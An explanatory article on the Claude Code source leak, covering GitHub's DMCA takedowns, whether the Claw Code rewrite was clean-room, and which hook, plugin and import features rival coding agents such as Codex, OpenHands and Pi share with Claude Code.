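According to Ars Technica, GitHub disabled 8,100 repositories in response to one takedown notice, and many of them were neither copies nor adaptations of the leak. Some reports made the episode sound even more aggressive. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* describes more than 8,100 takedown requests, and GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* says the notices removed more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations".

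The takedown couldn't remove copies from people's computers or other websites. It also didn't establish who owns the code or whether a rewrite infringes Anthropic's copyright, because GitHub can act on a DMCA notice without a judge considering the claim.

On 17 April, Anthropic also switched Claude Code from bundled JavaScript to a native program. It gave no reason in the release notes, and the change didn't stop users from finding the hidden markers in the program in June.

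### Was Claw Code a clean-room rewrite?

While GitHub was removing copies of the leaked source, developer Sigrid Jin published Claw Code, a Python rewrite of Claude Code's core design. Jin then rewrote it in Rust, and the later project page lists the code as 96% Rust.

Claw Code reached 100,000 GitHub stars in under 24 hours, according to Natural 20's *claude code got cloned in 2 hours*, though Barbaste and colleagues say it took days. Stars are similar to bookmarks, so they show interest but not that anyone used Claw Code for real work.

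Jin rewrote Anthropic's closed-source agent overnight with oh-my-codex, a tool built on OpenAI's open-source agent, Codex.

Jin called the result a clean-room rewrite. Natural 20 defines this as observing what a program does, reading its public documentation, and writing a new program with the same functions. A stricter version uses two teams:

1. The first team studies the original and writes a description of what it does.
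2. Someone checks that the description contains none of the original code.
3. The second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the description.

Phoenix Technologies used this method in the 1980s to write software compatible with IBM's personal computer. The separation is evidence that any similarities come from the task and not from copying.

Claw Code doesn't meet either definition, because reading the leaked harness wasn't separated from writing the new version. The work began with reading the harness's structure and continued in the same session to a working Python version with tests.

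That doesn't make Claw Code illegal. A clean room is a way to prove independence, but copyright law doesn't require one. Natural 20 and wshoffner, in *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, are right that copyright protects how a programmer expresses an idea and not the idea itself, so anyone can write an agent that checks deny rules before allow rules.

Both also conclude that Anthropic has no legal claim against the rewrite, but that doesn't follow. US copyright also covers translations and other derivative works, so changing the programming language isn't enough to avoid infringement. A court would have to compare the two programs and decide whether Jin copied only ideas and necessary functions, or also the way Anthropic's developers wrote and organised the code. Claw Code's project page disclaims ownership of the original and any connection to Anthropic, but that wouldn't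 help if the code were too similar.

Could an AI-written rewrite ever qualify? One agent could read the original and write a description, and a second agent with a new context window could write the program. The session logs would be good evidence that the second agent never received the source. However, there are several ways this could fail:

- The description might be so detailed that it reproduces the original almost line by line.
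- The person directing both agents might have read the source and passed on details from it.
- The second model might have seen the code in training. This is unlikely for a model released before the leak, but copies have since spread widely enough to end up in the training data of later ones.

The two-agent method could also make rewriting much less work. Phoenix needed two teams of engineers, while one person with a coding agent could attempt the same thing in a night. If courts accept such rewrites, keeping source code secret will protect a company less than it used to.

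wshoffner also questions whether Anthropic owns the code at all. US copyright requires a human author, and by Cherny's account Claude wrote a lot of Claude Code. But Anthropic's engineers also chose, edited and arranged code, which could give the company rights in at least some of it. The same argument would weaken Jin's claim to Claw Code, which an AI agent also helped to write.

### What other products took over

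Barbaste and colleagues compared April and July 2026 and concluded that developers had moved from arriving at similar ideas independently to imitating one another. In source code comments, Hermes' developers credit OpenCode, Codex, OpenClaw and Goose for particular features. All four projects publish their code.

Both sets of code date from after 31 March, so the comparison includes no version from before the leak. This seriously limits what it can show about the leak's effect. Older release notes and code changes partly make up for this.

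| Product | What it took from Claude Code | Where developers could find it without the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | The names of hook events | Anthropic's documentation |
| Codex | An importer for settings and sessions | Files on users' own computers |
| OpenHands | The plugin format | Anthropic's documentation and published plugins |
| Pi | Claude Code's identity when contacting Anthropic | The requests that Claude Code sends |

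OpenAI's release notes for Codex 0.114.0 list an experimental hooks engine with two events, SessionStart and Stop. GitClear's *Codex* (2026) dates that release to 10 March, three weeks before the leak. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Hooks Deep Dive* (2026) reports that by 26 March there was a third event, for prompts that the user submits. By then OpenAI was also working on PreToolUse and PostToolUse, initially for shell commands only (OpenAI, 2026).

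These are Claude Code's names, which Anthropic had published because users need them to write hooks. OpenAI seems to have been deliberately following an outside design. In a change from 19 March, OpenAI (2026) describes a new feature as "codex-specific" and as an extension to "the spec", which was probably Claude Code's documentation.

OpenAI kept the names but didn't have to copy the code behind them. OpenAI explains that matching command hooks in Codex start at the same time, so one can't prevent another from starting. Users must also review and trust most command hooks before they run.

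OpenAI's *Support external agent config detect and import* describes the first version of Codex's importer. It copied skills, converted a few settings, and turned CLAUDE.md into AGENTS.md, replacing references to Claude with references to Codex. It did not change an existing AGENTS.md that had text in it.

The available copy of this change has no date, but GitHub numbers proposed changes in order, and this one has a lower number than the hooks change released on 10 March. OpenAI's developers must therefore have proposed it before the leak.

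*The Codex CLI Agent Migration System* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by May the importer could also transfer hooks, subagents and recent sessions. It originally ran automatically at startup, but Classmethod's *I tried importing Claude Code's settings and chat history* reports that version 0.140.0 replaced this with an `/import` command. OpenAI's *Import to Codex* describes a similar option in the Codex app and says that importing doesn't change the user's existing setup.

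The leak could most easily have helped OpenAI with importing sessions, since OpenAI added that feature later and needed to understand how Claude Code records a conversation. But Claude Code stores those records as plain text on the user's computer, so a developer could learn the format by opening a few of them.

Hermes also has an importer, which converts Claude Code's allow and deny rules for shell commands into Hermes settings, according to Nous Research's *Import from Other Agents*. Users should check the converted rules, because two harnesses can interpret the same pattern differently.

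OpenHands looks for plugins in folders called `.plugin` and `.claude-plugin`, so it can load plugins written for Claude Code. Codex also accepts the `.claude-plugin` format, and OpenCode searches Claude Code's skills folder. Anthropic had to make these formats public because they are useful only if other people can write files in them.

OpenHands can also run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI as a backend, so its developers can offer Claude Code's features without rebuilding them.

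When someone signs in to Pi with a Claude subscription, Pi presents itself to Anthropic's servers as Claude Code. Barbaste and colleagues found that it copies the opening of Claude Code's system prompt, certain request headers and the capitalisation of tool names. This lets Pi use the subscription despite Anthropic's terms. Similarly, with a ChatGPT subscription, Pi contacts OpenAI's servers the way Codex does.

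A developer who records Claude Code's traffic can see all the details that Barbaste and colleagues list. Other programs had used Claude subscriptions before the leak, but Pi wasn't in the April study, so the comparison can't show when Pi started doing this. The leak may have helped more here than in the other cases, because it exposed how Claude Code proved that a request was genuine. Barbaste and colleagues don't say whether Pi reproduces that check.

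None of these four products clearly needed the leak. Anthropic's most widely adopted designs are ones it released deliberately. In July, nine of the eleven harnesses supported skills and eight supported MCP, counting Claude Code.

### Copying or convergence?

OpenHands and Claude Code both divide the system prompt into a static part followed by a dynamic one, so that the static part can stay in the prompt cache. Barbaste and colleagues say in their discussion of prompts that OpenHands "arrived at" this design "independently", but in their comparison of April and July they say that OpenHands adopted it from Claude Code.

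When two teams make the same design choice, copying is more likely if many other designs would have worked, because two teams could easily choose the only sensible option separately.

The names of hooks are a good example of a free choice. These are the names for a hook that runs before a tool:

| Harness | Name |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `PreToolUse` |
| Codex | `PreToolUse` |
| OpenHands | `pre_tool_use` |
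| Mistral Vibe | `before_tool` |
| OpenCode | `tool.execute.before` |

Any of these names would have worked, so Codex's exact match is strong evidence of copying, especially with several other names that match too.

Developers have much less choice about the order of a cached prompt. Anthropic's cache can reuse only an unchanged opening, so anyone who wants to save money will put the stable text first. Hermes also separates stable text from text that changes. Gemini CLI doesn't divide its prompt this way, and Barbaste and colleagues explain that Google's service didn't let developers control caching for each request. The design appears only where it saves money, as we would expect from convergence.

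OpenHands' version also differs from Claude Code's in having 18 named static sections, including one called Soul, instead of seven. An identical marker or a comment crediting Claude Code would be good evidence of copying, but Barbaste and colleagues mention neither. OpenHands' developers could have read the leaked source before they finished their version, but that doesn't mean they did. Independent design, perhaps helped by Anthropic's public documentation, is the better explanation on this evidence.

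Barbaste and colleagues describe deferred tool loading in Codex as independent, but Codex marks a deferred tool with `defer_loading`, the name Anthropic uses in its public API. Claude Code's own source uses `shouldDefer`. If Codex's developers borrowed the idea, the name suggests that they found it in Anthropic's documentation, not in the leak.

### What Claude Code took from its rivals

Claude Code was late to support AGENTS.md, its rivals' equivalent of CLAUDE.md. By June 2026, a request to add it had more than 5,270 reactions and was Claude Code's largest open feature request, according to *AGENTS.md vs CLAUDE.md* (yurukusa, 2026). Anyone who used both Claude Code and Codex had to keep two sets of instructions or link the files manually, for example by adding the line `@AGENTS.md` to CLAUDE.md.

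Anthropic added support on 18 September. Five days later, it extended that support to people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, and to those who have turned off usage reporting (Anthropic, 2026). By default, teams with both files still need the connecting line.

Claude Code can also import from its rivals. KernelTalks describes an `/import` command that brings in an AGENTS.md file, MCP servers, commands and skills. When Claude Code creates a new CLAUDE.md, it can draw on instruction files written for Cursor, Copilot, Devin and Windsurf, although this required an optional setting.

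Anthropic and OpenAI had the same commercial reason to support each other's files. Developers are more likely to try another agent if they can bring their instructions with them, although this also makes it easier for them to leave. Neither Anthropic's support nor OpenAI's importer required anyone's secret source code.
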